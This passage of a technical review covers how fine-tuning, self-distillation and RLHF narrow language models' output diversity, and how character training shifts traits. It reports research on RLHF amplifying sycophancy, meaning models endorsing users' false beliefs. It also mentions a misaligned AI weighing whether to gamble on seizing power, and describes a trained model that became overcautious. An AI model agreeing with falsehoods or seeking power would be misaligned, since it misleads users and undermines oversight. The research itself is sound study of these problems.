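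The third test used multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The table shows average scores over the four subjects, in per cent:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation with three demonstrations | 73.4 | 78.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |
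| Olmo 3 7B, self-distillation with three demonstrations | 68.7 | 75.3 |

The version with three demonstrations, which used a separate teacher for each one and averaged the losses, was no better at pass@16. In the one clear exception to the overall pattern, self-distilled Olmo models had the higher pass@16 in materials science (84.1% against 79.6%).

Pass@16 is a weak measure of variety on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guessed at random among four options would score 99%. Some of GRPO's advantage may therefore come from inconsistent final answers rather than a wider range of correct reasoning. The graph task is better evidence because the researchers could count the different routes directly.

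Token entropy would have been misleading on the science questions, where the self-distilled models had higher entropy than the GRPO models but lower pass@16. On the graph task, entropy was lower after self-distillation, but it did not distinguish GRPO from GRPO with the variety bonus.

Common replies supply most of the demonstrations, but something else must also contribute to the narrowing, such as the teacher's own preferences or the way the student learns from its samples. In the example with approaches A and B, an even mixture of demonstrations would lower the ratio from 2 to 1.5. On the graph task, however, Nicolicioiu and colleagues showed the teacher several sets of correct paths from other models, some more varied than others, and the students' paths had little variety whichever set the teacher saw.

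Hübotter and colleagues had already found that it matters how closely the context resembles the reply. In their programming experiments, the teacher normally saw feedback from running the code and, where available, a correct solution. When it also saw the student's original attempt, the trained student had lower entropy (0.23 nats instead of 0.38) and lower accuracy (44.5% instead of 48.3%). Even before training, the teacher wrote code with the same result as the attempt 30% of the time when it saw the attempt and 10% of the time when it didn't.

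### Averaging over contexts

The student has to give one distribution for a prompt, although the teacher's distribution changes with the context. Suppose there are three possible next tokens and two equally common contexts. The teacher's probabilities are (0.6, 0.39, 0.01) in one context and (0.6, 0.01, 0.39) in the other. The best single distribution depends on the divergence:

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy |
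|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, either context | 0.6 | 0.39 or 0.01 | 0.01 or 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Student with forward KL | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Student with reverse KL | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

Forward KL averages the probabilities, while reverse KL averages their logarithms, exponentiates, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The tilting formula gives the same distribution at β = 0. A single very low probability pulls down an average of logarithms much more than an ordinary average, so each of the last two tokens loses much of its probability because one context makes it unlikely. The first token gains, even though neither context gives it a probability above 0.6. Reverse KL therefore strengthens what the contexts share and weakens what varies between them.

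Suppose the student began at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the average over the two contexts when they are weighted equally. Forward KL would leave this distribution unchanged, but reverse KL would narrow it, even though the two contexts together give no reason to raise the first token's probability.

In maths training, the reference solutions differ, but each one shows the teacher where the reasoning should lead, so the teacher has less reason to hesitate or consider alternatives. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of on-policy self-distillation, collects evidence that such teachers give lower probability to words like "wait" and "maybe". A student can learn this directness even though it cannot learn a solution that it never sees. In one of the reviewed studies, models trained to reason at length lost up to 17% of their accuracy, in relative terms, after this kind of self-distillation.

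SDPO had a similar effect on style, but its replies were usually more accurate than GRPO's. They were also less than a third as long on average and had far fewer fillers such as "Hmm" and "Wait". Removing hesitation may therefore help when the hesitation is mostly repetition, and do harm when the model uses it to find another approach.

A context that allows many different replies should cause less narrowing. Robert and Qader describe a method that gives the teacher only a list of criteria for a good answer. The method preserved variety but improved accuracy very little.

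### Live, frozen and slowly updated teachers

In the example with three tokens, a student trained with reverse KL to a frozen teacher stops when it gives the first token a probability of 0.83. A live teacher, which uses the student's current weights, becomes more confident as the student does. If each context keeps changing the probabilities by the same factors, the next two targets give the first token 0.94 and then 0.98. With forward KL, the first token would stay at 0.6 even with a live teacher, but only because the teacher's two distributions average to the student's own.

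A frozen teacher avoids this loop but cannot improve. The usual compromise is an exponential moving average. After each update, the teacher's weights become

new teacher = ρ × old teacher + (1 − ρ) × student

where ρ, the decay, is slightly below 1. With a decay of 0.95, the teacher needs about 14 updates to close half the distance to a student that has stopped moving. Another option is to keep mixing the teacher with the initial model.

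Hübotter and colleagues compared these options on competitive programming. With a live teacher, the best accuracy within 90 steps was 36.1%, and training eventually became unstable. The best accuracy was 48.8% with a frozen teacher, 49.3% with a moving average and 50.6% with a mixture. Preventing the teacher from following the student too closely mattered much more than letting the teacher improve.

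To measure the effect on entropy, Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on the chemistry questions with SDPO's default settings, then changed one setting at a time. By default, SDPO uses an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL (a form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence) and a moving-average teacher with a decay of 0.95. It compares the student and teacher over the student's 100 most likely tokens and groups the remaining probability into one extra category.

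Entropy stayed stable with the default settings. It collapsed with pure reverse KL, even though the teacher still changed slowly, and also with a live teacher, even though the divergence was still mixed. The moving-average teacher behaved much like a frozen one. Comparing fewer tokens raised entropy, as long as the extra category remained. When entropy did not collapse, these choices changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

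Each Olmo setting was run only once, but the pattern recurred with Qwen3-0.6B on school maths problems, where each setting was run three times. Settings that lowered entropy more also worked only at smaller learning rates. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, reverse KL already left the model worse than before training, while mixtures closer to forward KL still improved it at up to three times that rate.

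These results help explain why none of the three methods uses plain reverse KL in practice. The formula of Nicolicioiu and colleagues assumes reverse KL and a frozen teacher, so it does not describe the usual methods exactly. A mixed divergence should weaken the tilt, while a teacher that follows the student can strengthen it over time.

A slow teacher may also only delay a collapse. Robert and Qader note that some collapses appear only after several hundred steps, so short experiments would miss them. They describe an alternative that freezes the teacher until the student's reward improves, then copies the student's weights into it. Its developers argue that a moving-average teacher absorbs some of the student's drift at every step.

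### When entropy rises instead

OPSD can instead raise a model's entropy too far. In *E²-OPSD*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B using forward KL and a frozen teacher that saw the reference solution. The student's entropy soon rose above the teacher's and kept drifting upwards, which they call entropy overshoot.

They attribute this partly to a mismatch between how the two models reason. Before training, the teacher, which had read the solution, wrote solutions averaging 836 tokens, while the student, which had to find the answer unaided, averaged 9,140. The average entropy was 0.190 nats for the teacher and 0.268 for the student, each on its own text. The teacher became much less certain when it had to continue the student's text instead. It was now scoring a long search that it would not have carried out itself.

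The other cause is forward KL. By the entropy identity, a student at the optimum has the teacher's average entropy plus any remaining mismatch, though this holds only approximately for OPSD because it caps the loss. Some mismatch always remains in self-distillation because the student is not given the solution, so forward KL is expected to leave the student with higher entropy than the teacher. Whether the student's entropy also rises above its initial level depends on how confident the teacher is on the student's text and how large the mismatch is.

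Zucchet and Linderman saw entropy rise in some longer runs on school maths and fall in others, with one run per setting. After 500 steps, pure forward KL had raised entropy well above its initial level. Every other setting ended below it, including a mixture that gave reverse KL a weight of only 0.25. These runs used a moving-average teacher, so entropy can rise without a frozen one. The reports of collapse and overshoot are therefore compatible, since reverse KL or a live teacher can start a loop of falling entropy, while forward KL can raise entropy when the teacher changes slowly or not at all.

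Liu and colleagues propose E²-OPSD, which uses forward KL at tokens where the student's entropy is at or below the teacher's and reverse KL where it is higher. It gives less weight to tokens where the two entropies are close. The teacher also sees a similar solved problem instead of the solution to the current one, so it has to work out the answer itself. This change to what the teacher sees reduced the forward KL between teacher and student on the student's text from 0.155 to 0.115 nats before any training.

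Average accuracy on four maths competitions, for Qwen3-1.7B, was:

| | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 44.5 |
| OPSD | 44.6 |
| OPSD with a similar problem as context | 46.0 |
| OPSD with the direction chosen by entropy | 47.6 |
| The same, with smaller updates where entropies are close | 48.4 |
| Full method | 48.9 |

The other three models tested gained less, at 1.2 to 2.1 points over the initial model. Jin and colleagues' method, which adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain, did not improve Qwen3-1.7B when the model was its own teacher (44.3%).

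The extra entropy from OPSD did not make the model's outputs usefully more varied. Qwen3-1.7B solved 52.4% of problems within two attempts before OPSD and 53.0% after it, a difference within the variation between evaluation runs. The full method reached 57.1%, with entropy close to the teacher's.

OPSD brought no improvement in these runs, although its developers reported gains. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on maths and programming and found that self-distillation helped only under narrow conditions. Success depended on how well the teacher's way of reasoning matched the student's, and on the full text in the teacher's prompt, not just whether it contained the answer. Outside those conditions, replies grew longer without improving, accuracy fell, or the model's behaviour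 collapsed.

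## Which training stages narrow a model, and which explanation fits

Chat models usually go through several kinds of fine-tuning in a row: supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation with a method such as DPO, then reinforcement learning. Some developers publish the model as it stood after each stage, so researchers can measure where variety disappears. The three explanations make different predictions:

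| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direction of the divergence** | At least as much variety as the data | Narrowing, if DPO behaves like the reverse-KL objective it comes from | Narrowing under a reverse-KL penalty |
| **Target distribution** | As much variety as the data | Narrowing, if the preferences favour some good replies over others | Fewer wrong answers, but unchanged proportions among equally rewarded ones |
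| **Own samples** | No effect, because the text is fixed | No effect, for the same reason | Narrowing, even among equally rewarded answers |

The own-samples prediction is strongest for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, concludes that without this penalty the model's outputs keep getting less varied as training continues. Adding the penalty preserves some variety but lowers accuracy on the training data.

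### Three lineages of Olmo 3

The most detailed stage-by-stage measurements come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, which followed the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model family, through three lineages:

- Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct started from Think's supervised model and learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning traces. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
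- RL-Zero is a group of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different rewards.

The researchers sampled 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, maths, programming and story writing. They removed any reasoning and measured the semantic diversity of the final answers. As a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks, the models retained:

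| | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93 |

Think lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning. Instruct started from a model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, and its own supervised fine-tuning reduced that loss to 38%. The first drop in Instruct's own training came at DPO.

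On story prompts, Think's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, even though a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

To check whether reasoning before answering had reduced diversity, the researchers made the Think models answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover, and on maths it hardly changed. But on summaries of Reddit posts it doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got much worse, so some of that diversity may have come from errors.

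### Why supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model most

The largest loss came from supervised fine-tuning. This is consistent with its mass-covering objective, forward KL, because it covers the fine-tuning data, not everything the base model could write. Suppose a base model gives four answers equally often, with an entropy of 1.39 nats, and the fine-tuning data contain only two of them, in a ratio of 70 to 30. A model that matches the data perfectly has an entropy of 0.61 nats. By the entropy identity, a model that matches the data imperfectly should have somewhat more entropy than the data on average, but it can still have far less than the base model.

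Think's training data came from only two teachers, and the diversity of its outputs fell most on questions about contested values and common misconceptions, by 78% and 79% on two test sets. Instruct, trained on broader data, then recovered some of that diversity. Both stages used the same loss, so the direction of the divergence cannot explain why one narrowed the model and the other broadened it. The difference in data is a more likely reason, although Instruct's training also differed in format and starting point.

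Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, varied the data in a more controlled way. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants, games simple enough for a program to find every optimal move. One dataset paired each board position with a single optimal move, and another included all the optimal moves. The two datasets had the same positions and the same total number of examples.

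Training on single moves made the model more accurate but much less varied. When it reasoned before moving, it nearly always chose the same move in a given position, even where others were just as good. Training on all the optimal moves preserved more variety, and when the model reasoned first, it was about as accurate on the training positions. Sha and colleagues calculated the highest entropy possible at each level of accuracy. The models trained on single moves fell below this limit, often early in training, so they had lost more variety than their accuracy required.

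How much fine-tuning narrows a model also depends on the loss. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models on the same instruction data with different losses and measured how much the wording of replies overlapped on two writing tasks. The standard loss increased overlap in 11 of 12 comparisons. For OLMo 2 13B on short writing prompts, overlap rose from 13.9 to 45.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. With their own loss, TOFU, it rose only to 21.3, and a judge model's quality score was 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the standard loss.

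TOFU fits a sharpened copy of the model's distribution to the data, which leaves the model itself less concentrated. It also puts more weight on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Klypa and Cherednichenko take its success as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning neglects rare patterns in the data and erodes what the model learned in pretraining. Training on narrow data therefore need not produce a narrow model. But TOFU is designed to make the model's distribution more spread out than the data's, so its success is compatible with the target explanation.

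### Preference optimisation

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the narrowing to DPO instead. The evidence comes from Zephyr, which other developers made from Mistral 7B by supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions about common misconceptions and grouped answers with similar wording into clusters. The main measure is the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one cluster. Liu repeated the test on Tulu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

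Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, studied OLMo 2 7B with a measure based on surprise. A separate language model reads nine of the model's replies and then predicts the tenth. The harder the tenth is to predict, the higher the score, with a deduction for incoherent text. The table shows both sets of results:

| | Base | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
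|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, questions with one cluster | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | – |
| Zephyr, average clusters | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | – |
| Tulu 3, questions with one cluster | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.5% |
| Tulu 3, average clusters | 9.46 | 9.02 | – | 9.31 |
| OLMo 2, surprise score | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |

Liu did not test Tulu 3 between DPO and reinforcement learning, so its last column combines the two stages.

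The case against DPO is weaker than Liu suggests. The rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is an increase from three questions to eight, and the average number of clusters fell about as much in supervised fine-tuning as in DPO. Token entropy does support the case, since it fell more in DPO (from 1.055 to 0.776 nats) than in supervised fine-tuning (from 1.175 to 1.055). In OLMo 2, however, about three-quarters of the total drop came from supervised fine-tuning.

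DPO's effect also varies with the training that came before it. In Olmo 3, DPO removed 23 percentage points of the base model's diversity from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had less diversity left by that stage. Zephyr and Tulu 3 both used DPO with β = 0.1, yet the later stages reduced the number of clusters in Zephyr and raised it in Tulu 3. Tulu 3 also had preference data from several domains, a correction for length, and extra reinforcement learning. So the form of the objective and β alone do not determine the outcome. The difference fits the target explanation, in which the preference data also matter, although the base models differed too.

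DPO generates no text during training, so learning from the model's own samples cannot explain the drops in Zephyr and Instruct. The other two explanations both fit, because DPO trains toward the optimum of an objective with a reverse-KL penalty, and preferences can make that optimum narrow, for example through typicality bias. None of these studies included the test needed to separate the two, which is training on the same preference pairs with different divergences. The two causes may also work together, as in Dymetman's example of a model that could not represent its target.

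### Reinforcement learning

The Think and Instruct lineages used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, so the direction of a penalty cannot explain any loss of diversity at that stage. The reward also does nothing to keep equally good answers in their original proportions.

The clearest loss was on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| | Base | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
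|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.172 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Think | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.051 |

In Instruct, diversity fell during reinforcement learning by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* attributes this drop to a reward that concentrates the model on its most common correct method, as the own-samples explanation predicts. But more than half of the drop reversed a rise during DPO, so the net fall over the two stages was less than half as large.

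The same stage hardly changed Think, which already solved 92% of the problems after supervised fine-tuning. This also fits the own-samples explanation, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all correct. But reinforcement learning raised Think's diversity on most tasks (from 0.081 to 0.117 on one programming test, for example), and the own-samples explanation does not predict that. One possible cause is that penalising likely but wrong tokens raises entropy, as Hao and colleagues found.

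Some of the lost diversity may have been wrong answers. When only correct answers were compared, 57–64% of the loss remained on maths, 83% on a test of following precise instructions, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests. If training had only removed wrong answers and kept the proportions among correct ones, little of the loss should have remained. These figures cover all the training stages together, so they do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

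The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, ranging from 88% with a programming reward to 99% with a reward for following instructions. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning barely narrows a model, because these models may have stayed diverse only because training changed them little. Their accuracy on GSM8K was 50–61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Despite the high average, three of the six models kept only about half of the base model's diversity on a set of general instructions.

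Longer training did not always reduce variety further. A second programming model, trained for more steps, was more varied than the first on all eight tasks outside maths, question answering and programming. The difference ranged from almost nothing on summaries of Reddit posts to about three-quarters on the general instructions. This does not fit the prediction that variety declines continuously, although few of those tasks resembled what the reward measured.

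### Favourites already present in the base model

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly reveals preferences that a model learned in pretraining. They sampled Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 models, in two sizes each, 50 times on each of 100 open-ended requests. Replies were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages made them only slightly more so. Largely the same requests produced the most uniform replies at each stage.

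They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics in the test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still came to favour one image for most topics, such as a river for time. Next they added one metaphor per topic to the data. When the added metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48–92% of new metaphors. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1–12%. The model did not adopt food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, and 48% of its metaphors about time still used a river.

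Fortier and colleagues conclude from this that supervised fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their results suggest a weaker conclusion, because the model picked up the implausible metaphor for time after five to seven copies, which made up less than 1% of the training examples. A habit of one or two teachers could appear thousands of times in a dataset as large as Think's. Fortier and colleagues also tested only five topics and fine-tuned only one base model.

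Base models showed similar favourites when the prompt resembled an assistant's reply. A plain request to complete a metaphor gave varied results, but when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", 87% of Llama's metaphors about time compared it to a river, while 85% of Olmo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's compared it to a thief.

This result complicates any comparison with a base model. A base model may continue a prompt as a forum post, a novel or an assistant's reply, and supervised fine-tuning makes it write almost entirely as an assistant. Measured variety would then fall even if the assistant-style replies were no more alike than before. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model plain prompts and the later versions prompts in a chat format, so the large drop they measured at supervised fine-tuning may partly reflect the shift to assistant-style text. Giving the base model an assistant-style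 prompt would help to separate this shift from any narrowing among the assistant-style replies. The favourites fit the target explanation for the later stages, since DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty both aim at a target that inherits the starting model's preferences.

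## How one round of character training shifts a trait

Most persona traits are spread across many possible replies, unlike a favourite image, such as the river for time, which is easy to spot in a single reply. A sarcastic model can be sarcastic in thousands of ways, each rare, so working out how training changes the trait means adding up the probabilities of all the replies that show it.

### From replies to the odds of a trait

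Let p be the trait rate of the reference model. At the optimum of reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL penalty, each reply has its reference probability times exp(R/β), divided by Z. Adding these up over the replies with the trait, and then over all the others, gives

new trait rate = p × M(with) / Z

new rate of other replies = (1 − p) × M(without) / Z

M(with) is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's replies that show the trait, and M(without) is the same average over its other replies. Dividing one line by the other removes Z:

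new odds = old odds × M(with) / M(without)

where the odds are the trait rate divided by one minus the trait rate.

Suppose that 2% of replies show a trait, which is odds of 0.0204, and that each of them earns a reward 0.1 higher than each reply without it. At β = 0.1 the two averages differ by a factor of e, so the odds rise to 0.0555 and the trait rate to 5.3%. The result depends heavily on β:

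| β | New trait rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 5.3% |
| 0.05 | 13.1% |
| 0.02 | 75.2% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% |

A reward gap of 0.1 in favor of the trait is small. Reward models usually use the logistic function to convert a reward gap into the probability that raters prefer one reply to another, so a gap of 0.1 means that raters choose the reply with the trait in 52.5% of comparisons.

Every reply with the trait gets the same reward here, so training doesn't change how likely these replies are relative to one another. The trait can therefore come to appear in almost every reply while the model still expresses it in as many ways as before.

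If stronger expression of a trait receives more reward, training makes the trait stronger as well as more frequent. Suppose that 1.5% of replies show the trait mildly and receive an extra reward of 0.05, while 0.5% show it strongly and receive an extra 0.25. The average extra reward for trait replies is 0.1. At β = 0.1, the mild replies rise to 2.3% of all replies and the strong ones to 5.7%. The trait rate therefore reaches 8.0%, compared with 5.3% if every trait reply received the same extra 0.1, and the strong replies grow from a quarter of trait replies to 71%.

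### Why training on human preferences can increase sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same relationship for a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They write it as a change in the rate:

change in trait rate = Cov(trait, exp(R/β)) / Z

The covariance is over the reference model's replies, with the trait counted as 1 when present and 0 when absent. It is positive exactly when M(with) is larger than M(without). When β is large, so that reward has little influence, the formula simplifies to

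change in trait rate ≈ p(1 − p) × (mean reward with trait − mean reward without) / β

In the 2% example at β = 1, this predicts a rise of 0.196 percentage points, and the exact rise is 0.206. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for a trait that appears in half of all replies and close to zero for one that appears almost always or almost never. A model that hardly ever endorses a given falsehood will therefore endorse it only slightly more often after weak optimisation, even if the reward favours agreement.

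Comparing mean rewards can wrongly predict whether a trait becomes more common when β is small, because exp(R/β) gives most weight to the highest rewards. Suppose that, of the replies that show a trait, 90% get a reward 0.05 lower than an ordinary reply and 10% get a reward 0.3 higher. Their mean reward is lower than an ordinary reply's, and at β = 1 the trait becomes slightly rarer. At β = 0.1, however, its odds rise by a factor of 2.6.

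Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can create it. If the reward model fits the raters' preferences exactly, the gap has the same sign as the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing reply. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower mean reward. For example, if raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs and 10% of the time in the other, agreement wins 50.5% of comparisons, but its average log-odds is slightly negative.

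The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief, such as a suggested wrong answer, to factual questions. For each question they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several replies from a model without telling it whether to agree, and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more replies, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

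The experiment supports the predicted direction of the change but does not test its size, and it selected among finished replies instead of training the model. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its supervised predecessor, even though the reward favoured correction on most questions. This is consistent with the formula, because a minority of questions with large reward gaps, on which the model was undecided, can outweigh a majority with small gaps.

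By the same formula, the smallest correction that stops a trait from growing is to subtract β log [M(with) / M(without)] from the reward of every reply that shows the trait. In the 2% example, that means subtracting 0.1. Shapira and colleagues derive this correction but do not train a model with it.

### Writing a character into a model

Sycophancy is a side effect. Character training aims at traits on purpose, and the first open implementation comes from Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*. They gave eleven personas, among them sarcastic, loving, poetic and deliberately malicious ones, to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The method has three stages:

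1. The researchers write a constitution, a list of about ten statements in the first person. One from the humorous persona is about finding thoughtful ways to bring levity into serious topics.
2. A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the student answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains the student to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
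3. The student writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as a biography of itself, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations between two copies of itself. It then trains on all of this text with supervised fine-tuning.

The second stage gives replies that show the trait an extremely large reward advantage over replies that don't. If the chosen reply always shows the trait and the rejected one never does, nothing in the preference data keeps the trait rate below 100%. A DPO β of 0.1, an extra KL penalty and a limited amount of training restrict how far the model shifts.

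To measure the result, Maiya and colleagues gave each model two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to pick one and adopt it without saying which. Another model then judged which trait the reply showed. From 25,000 such replies they calculated an Elo score for each trait, a rating used in chess to rank players by their wins and losses. Training on the loving constitution spread the scores much further apart. Scores rose for traits that fitted the persona and fell for opposing traits, although the constitution describes only what the model should be like. The three models also became more alike, with the average correlation between their trait rankings rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

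This convergence is between models, and any one model's replies may be as varied as before. An Elo score is also based on which trait a model picks when it has to choose between two, so it doesn't measure how often or how strongly the trait appears unprompted.

Two other tests come closer to a trait rate. In one, the researchers told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally, and a classifier tried to identify the persona from the reply. It succeeded far more reliably with the trained models than with models that only had a persona in their instructions. In the other, the original model wrote the first reply of a conversation in its usual assistant's voice, and the trained model had to continue. The table shows how well the classifier recognised the persona in that continuation, on a scale from 0 to 1:

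| | After DPO | After training on its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

One pass of training on self-written text made the persona considerably more persistent, but this doesn't establish that self-training itself was the cause. Almost all the text was about the model's character or written in it, and the researchers didn't compare it with the same amount of similar text from another model, or with the model's ordinary replies. They do mention a sign of narrowing, which they call model collapse. It was less severe when the training text included the self-conversations, which were much more diverse in wording than the reflections.

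The judge model rated the fully trained models' replies as more coherent than those of the DPO-only versions in 75–88% of comparisons, which suggests that the personas did not turn into caricatures. The researchers also report that the replies were more realistic and less exaggerated than those from activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activations towards a trait while it generates text.

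### Distilling risk aversion with reverse KL

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used a recipe much closer to the self-distillation methods described earlier. Their reason for choosing this trait is that a misaligned but cautious AI might accept a modest payment for cooperating, where a less cautious one would gamble on seizing more. The constitution asks for a specific degree of caution, defined by a utility function over money:

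u(x) = −exp(−0.01x)

An agent with this function values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it takes a sure $40 over the coin flip but takes a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. One statement in the constitution is that the model is "risk-averse, not timid".

The teacher was a frozen copy of the model with the constitution in its instructions, and the student saw no instructions. Over 500 steps, the student wrote replies of up to 512 tokens to 960 open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid one. The loss was reverse KL, with no reward. The experiment covered twelve versions of the constitution and four models, with one run each.

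This loss is lowest when the student shows the trait as often as the teacher does, whereas a reward can push the trait towards 100%. The constitution is also the same for every question, so the student isn't narrowed by averaging over different contexts.

The main test was a set of explicit gambles, a format that never appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the utility function, using the most successful constitution for each model:

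| | Before training | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3 | 84.6 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7 | 85.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7 | 87.3 | 85.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8 | 87.8 | 90.5 |

Both Qwen students scored far below their teachers, the smaller Gemma student nearly matched its teacher, and the larger Gemma student scored slightly above its teacher. That last gap is about one and a half standard errors, and the student was picked as the best of twelve. In the other 47 combinations of model and constitution, the student scored below its teacher, so on this test one round usually left the trait weaker than the teacher's.

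Matching the teacher closely on the training questions did not guarantee matching it on the gambles. At the end of training, the Qwen3.8-27B student had the smallest KL from its teacher of the four students in the table, at 0.012 nats per token, but also the lowest score.

The content of the constitution mattered. Gemma-4-31B ended at 19.3% after the same training with an unrelated persona, a guide to the minerals of a small town. Risk aversion also came with other changes. The most consistent was in the preference for immediate rewards, which rose on average in all four models.

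### The over-cautious Gemma student

In the main test, the careful choice was always the right one, so a model that simply avoided risk would score 100%. Other tests could tell calibrated caution from plain avoidance. In one set of 64 questions, the right choice was always a favourable gamble. In another, the model had to say what percentage of a budget to put into a gamble, and the best answer was 13% in a typical case. The Gemma-4-31B student did badly on both:

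| | Before training | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable gambles accepted | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Median share of budget put at risk | 100% | 36% | 0% |
| Median length of the budget reply, in tokens | 4 | 764 | 2 |

In three further tests where the safer option was right, the same student chose it every time. It had learned to avoid risk altogether, a stronger form of the trait than the constitution describes or the teacher shows.

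Mode-seeking alone does not seem to explain the overshoot. If a teacher is cautious in most of its replies and accepts risks in only a few, a student trained with reverse KL could settle on the caution and drop the exceptions, but the other three students had the same loss and did not overshoot in this way. Both Qwen students accepted at least 97% of the favourable gambles. The Gemma-4-12B student accepted only 59%, but its teacher accepted 58%.

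The reply lengths suggest a different explanation. The student may have learned the teacher's attitude without the calculation that moderates it, which would make the trait look exaggerated wherever the calculation matters. Under the constitution, the model should write out the expected utility of each option before choosing, and the teacher did so, typically over hundreds of tokens. Before training, Gemma-4-31B answered the budget questions with little more than a number. The student still did so after training, but its answer changed from 100 to 0. The training questions had no lists of options with exact probabilities, so they gave the student little practice at the calculation, and the 512-token limit would have cut off many calculations as long as the teacher's.

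The Qwen results fit this account too. On the budget questions, the Qwen students wrote longer replies than their teachers (medians of about 3,900 and 2,500 tokens) and gave the calibrated answer more often (75% against 56% for the smaller model, and 86% against 72% for the larger). They had trailed on the main test, where every model had to think briefly and return only the label of the option it chose. They may have done worse there partly because they lacked room to calculate.

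This evidence does not fully rule out reverse KL as the cause. Dhoot and colleagues did not train any model with forward KL, and they did only one run per constitution, so the 0% could be partly due to chance. All twelve Gemma-4-31B students also showed a milder version of the same problem. On a separate set of gambles that an overly cautious agent would get wrong, they each scored between 61.5% and 77.5%, compared with 82.0% before training and over 90% for the teachers. So this recipe fairly reliably made the larger Gemma model too cautious, whatever the cause. Training it again with forward KL, or making the existing student calculate before it answers, would help decide between the explanations.

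### Direct comparisons of forward and reverse KL

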